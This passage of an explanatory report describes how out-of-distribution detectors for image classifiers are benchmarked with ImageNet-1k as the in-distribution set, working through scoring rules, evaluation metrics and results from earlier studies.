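# ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution benchmark for out-of-distribution detection

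## What does an out-of-distribution detection benchmark measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. In image recognition, the model is a classifier, usually a neural network, that gives every picture one label from a fixed list. An OOD detector flags pictures that no label on the list fits. Most large studies of these detectors define the known classes using ImageNet-1k, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Images that show one of those classes are in-distribution (ID). A benchmark measures how well a detector separates ID images from a second set of images that show none of the classes.

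A classifier needs this addition because of the way it arrives at a label. For an image $x$ the network computes one number per class, the logit $f_i(x)$, which is higher the stronger the evidence for class $i$. The softmax function then converts the $C$ logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier's class probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and it outputs the class with the highest probability. There is no class for "none of these", so a network trained only on animals will label a picture of a truck as some animal.

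A classifier seldom spreads its probabilities evenly across the classes when given a meaningless input, because the exponential in the softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

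A medical diagnosis model may fail without warning, classifying with high confidence when it should pass a difficult case to a doctor. With a working detector, a system such as a self-driving car can switch to a cautious fallback policy or defer to a person, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) note in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The detector must also let ordinary inputs through, because one that rejected everything would catch every unknown image but make the classifier useless.

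### The task and the detector

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", but image classification usually uses it more narrowly than the words suggest. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) give the working definition in *In or Out?*: an image is OOD if it contains no object from any ID class, not even in the background. An unusual-looking image can still be ID, such as a blurry photograph of a dog for a classifier with dog classes, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark and software package for comparing detectors. The detector should also accept an ID image that the classifier gets wrong, for example by confusing two breeds of dog that are both among its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting such errors as a separate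 problem.

Almost every detector in this literature has the same simple form. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, write it as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \gamma \\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) < \gamma \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the scoring rule, a formula that turns the network's outputs into one number, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. One chooses $\gamma$ so that a high share of ID images, typically 95%, scores at or above it. This takes only ID images, which matters in practice, because nobody can collect examples of everything unknown in advance. For two detectors on the same trained network, the difference lies in $S$.

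### Five scoring rules

The five rules below are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without changing its weights. A toy example with invented numbers helps to tell most of them apart. Suppose a classifier has three classes, husky, malamute and teapot. A photograph of a husky produces the logits 10, 9 and 0, since the two sled dogs look alike. A photograph of a whale, which is OOD here, produces 5, 1 and 0.

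**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i\, p(y=i \mid x)$$

The idea is that a network tends to be less sure of its answer on an unfamiliar image. This can work even when the probabilities are unreliable. In the noise experiment, 91% was far too high a confidence, but real digits generally scored higher, and a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

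**MaxLogit** skips the softmax and takes the largest logit directly:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_i f_i(x)$$

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the maximum logit score for classifiers with many classes, some of which look alike. Such a classifier splits its probability among the similar classes, which lowers the MSP even when the image is familiar. In the toy example, the husky gets an MSP of only 0.73 because most of the remaining probability goes to "malamute", while the whale gets 0.98. Logits aren't normalized across classes, so a high logit for "malamute" doesn't lower the logit for "husky".

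**Energy** combines the evidence for all classes on a logarithmic scale. With the sign that gives ID images the higher score, the rule of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is

$$S_{\text{Energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how far the largest logit dominates the sum. At $T = 1$ the result is never below MaxLogit and never more than $\log C$ above it, which for 1,000 classes is about 6.9. The three rules so far are in fact tied together by an identity that Liu and colleagues derive, here in the notation above and with $T = 1$:

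$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - S_{\text{Energy}}(x)$$

MSP therefore depends only on the gap between MaxLogit and Energy. Adding 5 to every logit raises both of them by 5 but leaves MSP unchanged. So the choice between MSP and the other two depends on whether the overall level of the logits carries useful information. Liu and colleagues show a case where it does. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and an OOD photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but Energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

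They also argue on theoretical grounds that Energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs and softmax confidence is not. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits shifts Energy but leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not by itself fix the level of Energy. Whether known images generally end up with larger logits must be checked by experiment. *TriScore* (2026), which still uses Energy as one of its components, points to a related weakness, that some classes receive systematically larger logits than others regardless of the image. It corrects for this by first subtracting each class's average logit on ID images.

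**KL Matching**, also from Hendrycks and colleagues, compares the full list of probabilities with a typical one. For each class $k$, one averages the softmax outputs of all validation images that the network assigns to $k$. This average is the template $d_k$. A new image gets the score

$$S_{\text{KL}}(x) = -\min_k \text{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,d_k\,\big], \qquad \text{KL}[p \,\|\, d] = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{d_y}$$

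where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. The rule allows for the fact that networks are habitually sure about some classes and habitually torn about others. If the template for "husky" is 0.72 husky, 0.27 malamute and 0.01 teapot, the husky photograph fits it almost exactly. The whale does not, because the network is *too* sure of it. The templates need no labels, but every image has to go through a comparison with all of them, so the work grows with the square of the number of classes. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) judges this harmless at 1,000 classes and prohibitive at tens of thousands.

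| Scoring rule | Husky (ID) | Whale (OOD) | Scores the ID image higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.73 | 0.98 | no |
| MaxLogit | 10 | 5 | yes |
| Energy, $T=1$ | 10.31 | 5.02 | yes |
| KL Matching | −0.01 | −0.25 | yes |

**Mahalanobis distance** leaves the logits aside. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, work with the features $h(x)$, the vector of numbers that the network's last layer receives and turns into logits. From the training images they compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely features scatter around their class mean in each direction. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

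$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c\; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. Suppose features usually differ from their mean by 3 units in one direction and by 0.5 in another, independently. An image 2 units from the mean in the first direction has an unremarkable squared distance of $(2/3)^2 \approx 0.44$, while one 2 units away in the second has a squared distance of $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$. Features are useful because the softmax can be confident about an image that is far from all the training data, if the image lies well inside one class's decision region.

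This formula is only the core of the published method. Lee and colleagues also perturb each image slightly before scoring it and combine scores from several network layers. In their test with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the core formula detected 54.51% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and the full method detected 96.42%. Results reported for "Mahalanobis" in two papers may therefore come from rather different detectors.

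### ImageNet-1k and the parts of a benchmark

A benchmark needs five things to evaluate a scoring rule: ID training images, a classifier trained on them, ID test images not used in training, OOD test images, and a metric. Some rules also use the training images to compute means or templates. Each test image passes through the network once, which produces the logits and features for computing its score $S(x)$. The metric then summarizes the ID and OOD scores in a single number. Detection metrics don't depend on whether the network classified the ID images correctly.

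ImageNet-1k provides the first three parts more or less ready-made. The dataset contains 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), along with 100,000 test images whose labels are not public. Researchers therefore test on the validation images. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use 45,000 of them as the ID test set and the other 5,000 to choose detector settings. They leave the training set unchanged so that anyone can use a publicly available ImageNet classifier without retraining it.

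The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words into synsets, which are sets of synonyms for a single concept. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "crane", which has one synset for the bird and another for the machine. ImageNet-1k has a separate class for each. WordNet also arranges its synsets in a hierarchy, with "dog" above the breeds and "animal" above "dog".

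ImageNet-1k is a subset of ImageNet, which contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets as of August 2014 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The full collection is now usually called ImageNet-21k. The organisers of the challenge, an annual image recognition competition, chose 1,000 synsets as a standard task. They made sure that no class is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so the list cannot contain both "dog" and a breed of dog.

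That rule holds only among the 1,000 classes. As Bitterwolf and colleagues explain, a class from the rest of ImageNet-21k can be broader or narrower than one of them. For example, "king vulture" is a class in ImageNet-21k but not in ImageNet-1k, which has the class "vulture", so a photograph of a king vulture is ID. The images left in ImageNet-21k after removing ImageNet-1k are therefore not all OOD.

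ImageNet-1k's organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines, and paid workers confirmed that each one showed its intended class. Each image has exactly one label, which identifies one object in the frame even if others are present. Some labels are also wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet* recounts that the validation and test images come from a later round of collection, up to three years after the first, which tried to repeat the original process. They are therefore not a random sample of the pool that the training images came from, and even the ID side of the benchmark only approximately matches the training distribution.

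### Three metrics, worked by hand

A detection metric must account for two kinds of error, accepting an OOD image and rejecting an ID one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other. Papers differ on whether they call ID or OOD images positive. This report treats ID images as positive, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts.

**FPR95**, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is fixed so that 95% of ID images pass. Lower is better. A detector that scored images at random would also accept 95% of OOD images, so 95% is the chance level.

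Take 20 ID images and 10 OOD images. Accepting 95% of the ID images means accepting 19 and giving up the one with the lowest score, so the threshold sits at the second-lowest ID score. Let the lowest ID score be 0.22 and the second-lowest 0.35, with the other eighteen higher. The OOD images score

0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.77.

Three of the ten OOD images score at or above 0.35, so FPR95 is 30%. If the second-lowest ID image scored 0.27 instead of 0.35 and nothing else changed, the threshold would drop to 0.27, six OOD images would pass, and FPR95 would double to 60%. With tens of thousands of ID test images, no single image affects the result this much, but FPR95 still measures the detector's performance at only one threshold, which is determined by the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images.

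**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold loosens. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here, an ID image) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (an OOD image). AUROC is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing.

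One can compute it by counting pairs of one ID and one OOD image. If four ID images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, there are 12 such pairs.

| ID score | OOD scores that it beats | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

The ID image has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 75%. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so a transformation that preserves the order, such as taking logarithms, changes neither. This is why one can use them to compare MSP, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, with a Mahalanobis detector whose scores are in the negative thousands.

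In the example with 20 ID and 10 OOD images, the change from 0.35 to 0.27 doubled FPR95 but lowered AUROC by only 1.5 percentage points, because the ID image no longer had the higher score in 3 of the 200 pairs. The two metrics can even rank two rules in opposite orders. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and a collection of texture photographs as OOD, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with Energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. Which rule was better on those images depends on whether one cares about the 95% threshold in particular.

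Neither figure depends on how common OOD images are, though this can matter a great deal in deployment. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches 70 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID images, which is 495. A person reviewing the 565 flagged images would find that only about one in eight is OOD.

**AUPR**, the area under the precision-recall curve, takes the proportions of ID and OOD images into account. Recall is the share of positive images that the detector finds, and precision is the share of images it labels positive that are positive. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive image. With the seven scores above and ID as positive, the ID images are in places 1, 2, 4 and 6. The precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, so AUPR is 85.4%. With OOD as positive, the ranking starts from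 the lowest score, and the OOD images are in places 1, 3 and 5. The precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so AUPR is 75.6%. AUROC is 75% whichever class is positive.

Adding a second copy of each OOD image to the test set doesn't change the detector. It now ranks 18 of 24 pairs correctly, so AUROC stays at 75%, but AUPR with ID as positive falls from 85.4% to 77.5%. The chance level also falls, because a random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positive images in the test set. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, with CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of scenes as OOD, MSP reached an AUPR of 89% with ID as positive and 97% with OOD as positive. Guessing would have scored 33% and 67%, so the 89% result is further above chance.

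## Why is ImageNet-1k the usual in-distribution set?

Researchers first developed OOD detectors on much smaller datasets. MNIST has ten classes of handwritten digits, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes. Networks for such small images train quickly, which makes it easy to try out new ideas.

Huang and Li doubted that results on these datasets would carry over to practical systems. A self-driving car's cameras capture far larger images and far more kinds of object. The small benchmarks also had other faults. Zhang and colleagues exclude two OOD test sets from earlier work, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because obvious artefacts in the images make detection trivial. A detector can do well on such a set by responding to the artefacts instead of the unfamiliar objects. Other studies split a single dataset, for example using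 six CIFAR-10 classes as ID and the other four as OOD. This removes most of these shortcuts because all the images come from the same source, but a six-class problem is even further from practical use.

### What happens as the number of classes grows

Huang and Li tested how the number of classes affects OOD detection. They drew classes at random from ImageNet-1k, in ten sets ranging from 50 to 1,000 classes, and sampled 700 training images per class. On each set they trained a ResNetv2-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers, and used MSP as the scoring rule. They used the same four OOD test sets each time. The average share of OOD images wrongly accepted as in-distribution (FPR95) rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

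According to *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection*, one cause is that a longer list of classes may contain more that resemble each other, like the husky and the malamute, which lowers the MSP of ID images. A random set of 50 ImageNet-1k classes that includes the husky has about a 5% chance (49 in 999) of also including the malamute, while the full list always includes both. The detector then needs a lower threshold to keep accepting 95% of ID images, so it also accepts more OOD images.

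The other cause is that an OOD image is more likely to resemble a known class when there are more of them. For example, ImageNet-1k has a "lakeside" class, and the OOD images from SUN, a collection of scene photographs, include ponds. Only one in twenty random 50-class subsets contains "lakeside", so a network trained on 50 classes will seldom have learned anything that looks like a pond. Huang and Li describe the problem geometrically, as a boundary between known and unknown that has to enclose every class and becomes more complex with each one.

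The experiment changes several things besides the number of classes, including the size of the training set, which grows from 35,000 to 700,000 images at 700 images per class. Huang and Li therefore repeated the experiment with the total fixed at 35,000, which leaves only 35 images per class at 1,000 classes. On the iNaturalist test set, which consists of plant photographs, FPR95 rose by 56.74 percentage points, compared with 42.34 points in the original experiment. The larger training set had made the increase smaller, so it cannot explain why FPR95 rises with more classes.

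The effect of the classes' similarity is harder to separate from the effect of their number, because a random set of 50 classes contains few similar ones. Fifty dog breeds might be harder to work with than 200 unrelated objects, but Huang and Li did not test a small set of similar classes. They also state that all their experiments used networks already trained on all of ImageNet-1k. If that includes this experiment, even the 50-class classifier relied on features learned from all 1,000 classes, and the result may not hold for a network trained on only 50.

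The effect varies by detector. Huang and Li's own method, MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, lost only 4.76 points on iNaturalist in the experiment with 700 images per class. The steep rise with MSP therefore doesn't show that detection with 1,000 classes has to be poor.

### Success on CIFAR need not carry over

The full Mahalanobis detector caught nearly all the OOD images in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, but it failed on ImageNet-1k. In Huang and Li's comparison, its AUROC averaged 62.02% over the four test sets, against 79.29% for MSP and 82.74% for Energy. On iNaturalist its AUROC was 46.33%, slightly worse than guessing. It also took 145.4 minutes to process 60,000 images, while MSP took 3.1 minutes.

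Zhang and colleagues ran many detectors on both kinds of dataset, so we can check whether this was an isolated case. They divide the OOD test sets into near-OOD, which are hard to tell from ID images, and far-OOD, which are easy. The table gives their AUROC on the far-OOD sets, in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k. Relative Mahalanobis is a later version of the Mahalanobis rule. KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training images. Before computing an Energy score, ReAct caps unusually large feature values, while ASH removes some feature values and rescales the rest.

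| Scoring rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.73 | 77.76 | 90.13 | 85.23 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.72 | 69.39 | 74.72 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 92.20 | 82.92 | 88.06 | 86.38 |
| KNN | 92.96 | 82.40 | 93.16 | 90.18 |
| ReAct | 90.42 | 80.39 | 92.31 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 78.49 | 80.58 | 93.90 | 95.74 |

ASH is the worst of the six methods on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1k, so a researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have discarded it. On the near-OOD sets, KNN beats MSP when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set (90.64% to 88.03%) but loses to it when ImageNet-1k is (71.10% to 76.02%).

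These comparisons are most reliable within a column, because the CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks use different OOD images, and Zhang and colleagues used a larger network for ImageNet-1k than for the other three datasets. Still, the number of classes alone probably doesn't explain the differences between columns. MSP does worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000. Mahalanobis is already well behind MSP on CIFAR-100, so it can fail without large images or 1,000 classes.

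Later results for Mahalanobis are much better than 62.02%. In *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Rakotoarivony (2025) tested it on the same four collections of OOD images and obtained an average AUROC of 83.57%. The test used BiT-S-R101x1, the pretrained network named in Huang and Li's main comparison. The two studies' results differ by about 3 points for MSP but by more than 21 for Mahalanobis, so most of the Mahalanobis gap probably comes from how each study implemented the rule or prepared the features. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, Rakotoarivony's figure rose to 92.31%.

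Researchers have also changed the rule itself. Relative Mahalanobis adds a second distance, computed from the mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all training images without regard to class:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = S_{\text{Maha}}(x) + (h(x)-\mu_0)^{\top}\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_0)$$

An image that is unusual in a way unrelated to its class is far from both its class mean and the overall mean, so subtracting the second distance from the first cancels much of it. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1k, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 76.99% for this version and 55.44% for the original.

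Müller and Hein (2025, *Mahalanobis++*) suggest why the original rule works on some networks and not on others. The rule assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. In a space of a thousand or so dimensions, this implies that the feature vectors of one class should all have nearly the same length. They found that in one transformer, SwinV2-B, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes. Images with longer feature vectors were farther from every class mean, whether or not they were ID. Many OOD images had short vectors, so they were close to the class means and passed as ID. Even plain black images can pass this way, because they produce little activity in the network.

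Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2}$$

Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD test sets, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. A ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss went from 95.5% to 44.5%, which accounts for more than a point of the average gain. Three networks got worse, including an ordinary ResNet-50, which went from 49.5% to 52.0%. MSP averaged 52.7% on the same classifiers, so even the unmodified Mahalanobis rule beat it, the reverse of Huang and Li's ranking. Moving from CIFAR to ImageNet-1k had exposed a real weakness in the Mahalanobis rule, but results from one network made the weakness seem more general than it was.

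### Reasons for the choice

The first two reasons for using ImageNet-1k concern realism. It has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, and they cover a wide range of everyday objects. Its photographs are also larger, so they look more like the camera images a deployed classifier would receive. Huang and Li resized their test images to 480 by 480 pixels, which is 225 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image has. The better results on ImageNet-200 than on CIFAR-100 suggest that larger images don't necessarily make detection harder.

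The third reason is that published classifiers save computation. Training a network on more than a million photographs takes a lot of computation, but many organisations have published classifiers that anyone can download. A post-hoc rule needs only one of these classifiers and the images. Müller and Hein could test 44 networks because all of them were publicly available. Methods that need some training also benefit. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression* leaves the downloaded network unchanged and trains only the final layers. Computing the network's outputs once and storing them cut a training step from about 952 milliseconds to 115.

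This convenience affects which methods do well. On ImageNet-1k, Zhang and colleagues found that post-hoc rules were the best detectors, whereas on CIFAR several methods that change the training did better. They suggest that such methods may need larger networks or longer training. But they could not test some of these methods on ImageNet-1k because the available hardware could not run them. NPOS, for example, reached a far-OOD AUROC of 94.49% on ImageNet-200, higher than any post-hoc rule, but has no ImageNet-1k result in their comparison. Zhang and colleagues also left out methods that train on examples of OOD images, since it is hard to find suitable images that don't overlap with the OOD test sets. Post-hoc rules may therefore rank highest on ImageNet-1k partly because some other methods were too hard to test there.

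The fourth reason is that earlier studies used ImageNet-1k. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression* justifies using the dataset by citing those studies, since this "allows us to properly compare methods". This is a sensible reason for any one researcher, because a shared ID set removes one of the differences between papers. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets in more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition, a closely related task, and found no consistent pattern.

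The convention also reinforces itself, because every paper that reports results on ImageNet-1k gives later papers more results to compare with. A researcher who preferred another in-distribution set would have to rerun every competing method on it. The convention could therefore persist even if a better dataset appeared, and its popularity is not evidence that ImageNet-1k is the best choice.

### Current practice and the alternatives

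ImageNet-1k was still the usual ID set in 2026. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) describe its validation set as the ID reference for the most popular large-scale OOD benchmarks. They also use it that way, with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers. CIFAR is still used as a small-scale test. Rakotoarivony reports results on both CIFAR and ImageNet-1k, as do Müller and Hein.

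Although ImageNet-1k is convenient, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 655 of its validation images, about 1.3%, show none of its 1,000 classes. They removed these and another 980 images that they could not label confidently, which left 48,365 ID images. Most earlier studies counted the images with none of the classes as ID, so they scored a detector as wrong when it correctly rejected one.

ImageNet-200 is the closest substitute. Zhang and colleagues introduced it so that researchers with less computing power could still work with large images and many classes. It has the same OOD test sets as their ImageNet-1k benchmark, and the 800 remaining classes can supply OOD images for training. The smaller dataset let them train a small network three times and report how much the results varied. ImageNet-200 is useful for developing a method, but it doesn't fully predict results on ImageNet-1k,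 so claims about 1,000 classes still need to be tested there. On the near-OOD sets, MSP scores higher than ASH with 200 classes (83.34% to 82.38%) but lower with 1,000 (76.02% to 78.17%). The two benchmarks use different networks, which may partly explain the reversal.

ImageNet-100, a name for various 100-class selections from ImageNet-1k, takes even less compute. It keeps the large photographs but has no more classes than CIFAR-100. Because the selections differ, two papers that report results on "ImageNet-100" may use different ID classes.

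A larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, could also serve as the ID set, as it did in one of Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments. With about 21,000 classes, it would test whether a detector still works when there are many more known classes. But its classes overlap, as "vulture" and "king vulture" do, so a photograph may have two correct answers. Suitable OOD images are also harder to find. SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD sets in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, takes its 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21k, all of which would be ID. Hendrycks and colleagues had to assemble photographs of species that ImageNet-21k does not include.

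For a particular application, the natural ID set is the kind of data its classifier will see, such as medical scans or satellite images. ImageNet-1k results are a poor guide to performance on such data. Detectors change rank between CIFAR and ImageNet-1k even though both consist of everyday photographs, so there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold for X-rays. A hospital choosing a detector should therefore test it on its own images. ImageNet-1k is more practical for comparing detection methods in general, because it has far more public classifiers and published results than any specialised dataset.

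## How did earlier large-scale studies use ImageNet-1k?

The first large-scale studies all used ImageNet-1k, but in different ways. Some treated all 1,000 classes as known, while others used only 200 or 500, and they drew their OOD images from different sources. Practice started to become more uniform in 2021 with Huang and Li's four test sets, though alternatives to those soon appeared.

### Half the classes as unknown

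Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, trained a classifier on 500 ImageNet-1k classes and treated the other 500 as OOD. The classifier, a fairly small convolutional network called ResNet-18, had 78.04% accuracy on the known classes. This split helps avoid overlap between known and OOD classes because no ImageNet-1k class is a broader version of another. Both halves also come from the same collection process, so a detector gains little from differences in style or image quality.

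Roady and colleagues ran two further tests on the same network. One used random noise as the OOD images, and the other used photographs from the scene dataset Places-434, excluding the 18 classes it shares with ImageNet-1k. Each test used 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images. The table gives AUROC in percent for three scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Random noise | Places-434 | Other 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
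| MSP | 97.6 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| ODIN | 100.0 | 90.6 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.6 | 59.2 | 68.9 |

ODIN starts from MSP and makes two changes. It divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax, and it adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The adjustment tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. Roady and colleagues tuned both steps using random noise as the OOD examples. This kept the OOD photographs out of the tuning, but the noise column therefore tests ODIN on the kind of image they tuned it on.

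For MSP and ODIN, the other 500 ImageNet classes were the hardest test. Mahalanobis did worse on Places-434 than on those classes, so the order of difficulty depends on the scoring rule. ODIN's lead also depended on the ID set. When Roady and colleagues trained on half of the Places-434 classes and tested on the other half, ODIN's AUROC was 47.4%, slightly worse than guessing, and MSP's was 58.9%.

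They also trained the network with extra "background" images that belong to none of the known classes. For the ImageNet-1k classifier, these came from Places-434. This training improved MSP from 82.3% to 91.0% on Places-434, but only from 78.5% to 79.5% on the other 500 ImageNet-1k classes. The gain on Places-434 may be larger partly because the training and test images came from the same collection, so the gain on the ImageNet-1k classes is a better guide to how much background images help with unfamiliar classes.

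Later studies mostly kept all 1,000 classes as ID, probably because published ImageNet-1k classifiers were trained on every class and so can't be used when some classes are held out as OOD.

### ImageNet-O: images chosen to fool a classifier

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O, a set of OOD images from the rest of ImageNet. They removed the ImageNet-1k classes from the full collection, ran the remaining images through a ResNet-50 and kept those to which it gave an ImageNet-1k label with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 clear images by hand. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus*, which is OOD but looks like the known class "triceratops".

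Their test uses only 200 of the 1,000 classes as ID, and these cover most of ImageNet-1k's broad categories. The 200 classes have 10,000 validation images, and one in six test images is OOD, so a random detector's AUPR is 16.67% with OOD as the positive class.

With MSP, a ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, which is near chance. This is unsurprising, because the selection removed every image on which such a network was unsure. The 16.1% score of DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network, is more informative because it suggests that the images trigger weaknesses many networks share. The larger vision transformer DeiT-base reached 24.8%, still far from the maximum of 100%. MaxLogit was slightly worse than MSP across more than ten networks, even though selecting images by MSP's confidence had put MSP at a disadvantage.

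ImageNet-O therefore tests detectors on known failures. It doesn't estimate how often a detector would fail on OOD images in general, because a random sample of those images wouldn't contain such a high proportion of misleading ones.

### One paper, two sets of experiments

*A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) used all 1,000 classes as ID. Most of the paper is about finding unfamiliar objects within street scenes, but one experiment tests whole images with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. That experiment uses three synthetic OOD sets (two kinds of random noise and computer-generated blobs) and three sets of photographs, from Textures, the scene collection LSUN, and Places365, a 365-class version of Places.

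The paper does not describe removing Places365 classes that are also in ImageNet-1k, such as "barn" and "volcano". A detector that classifies a Places365 photograph of a volcano as in-distribution is therefore correct, but the test counts this as an error.

In this experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced KL Matching, which compares the predicted class probabilities for an image with a typical pattern for each class. Its AUROC averaged 88.73% over the six sets, against 84.60% for MSP. They also report FPR95, but they treat OOD images as positive, so their figure is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. Their FPR95 values therefore can't be compared with Huang and Li's, but this choice doesn't affect AUROC.

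Hendrycks and colleagues published the final version in 2022 as *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, with a different main experiment. The new experiment uses ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k, as the ID set and a new collection named Species as the OOD set. They built Species from more than 700,000 photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife. The photographs show over a thousand species in ten groups, such as fish, fungi and protozoa. None of these species is an ImageNet-21k class, so that they would be new to networks trained on ImageNet-21k.

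The final version also gives MaxLogit a larger role. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues had used it only for classifiers that can give an image several labels at once. On Species, a convolutional network's AUROC averaged 63.2% with MaxLogit and 54.6% with MSP, and two other types of network gave similar results. They write that MaxLogit outperformed MSP on every OOD set, but their table shows two small exceptions. For mammals, MSP scored higher with a vision transformer (47.6% to 47.5%) and with MLP-Mixer (48.1% to 46.3%), a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention. All four scores are below the 50% expected by chance.

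The ImageNet-1k experiment moved to the appendix, which adds MaxLogit to the comparison on the original six OOD sets. KL Matching has a higher average AUROC than MaxLogit across all six (88.7% vs. 87.2%), but a lower one on the three photographic sets (81.0% vs. 82.3%). Its overall lead comes mainly from the blobs, on which it scores 99% and MaxLogit 79%. A user who expects photographs would have reason to prefer MaxLogit, which also needs no validation images to build templates.

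The two versions also define KL Matching slightly differently. In the 2019 version, the template for a class is the average softmax output over validation images with that true label, while the final version groups the images by the network's predictions. Citing "Hendrycks et al." for an ImageNet result or a definition of KL Matching is therefore ambiguous unless the citation gives the version.

### MOS: sorting the classes into groups

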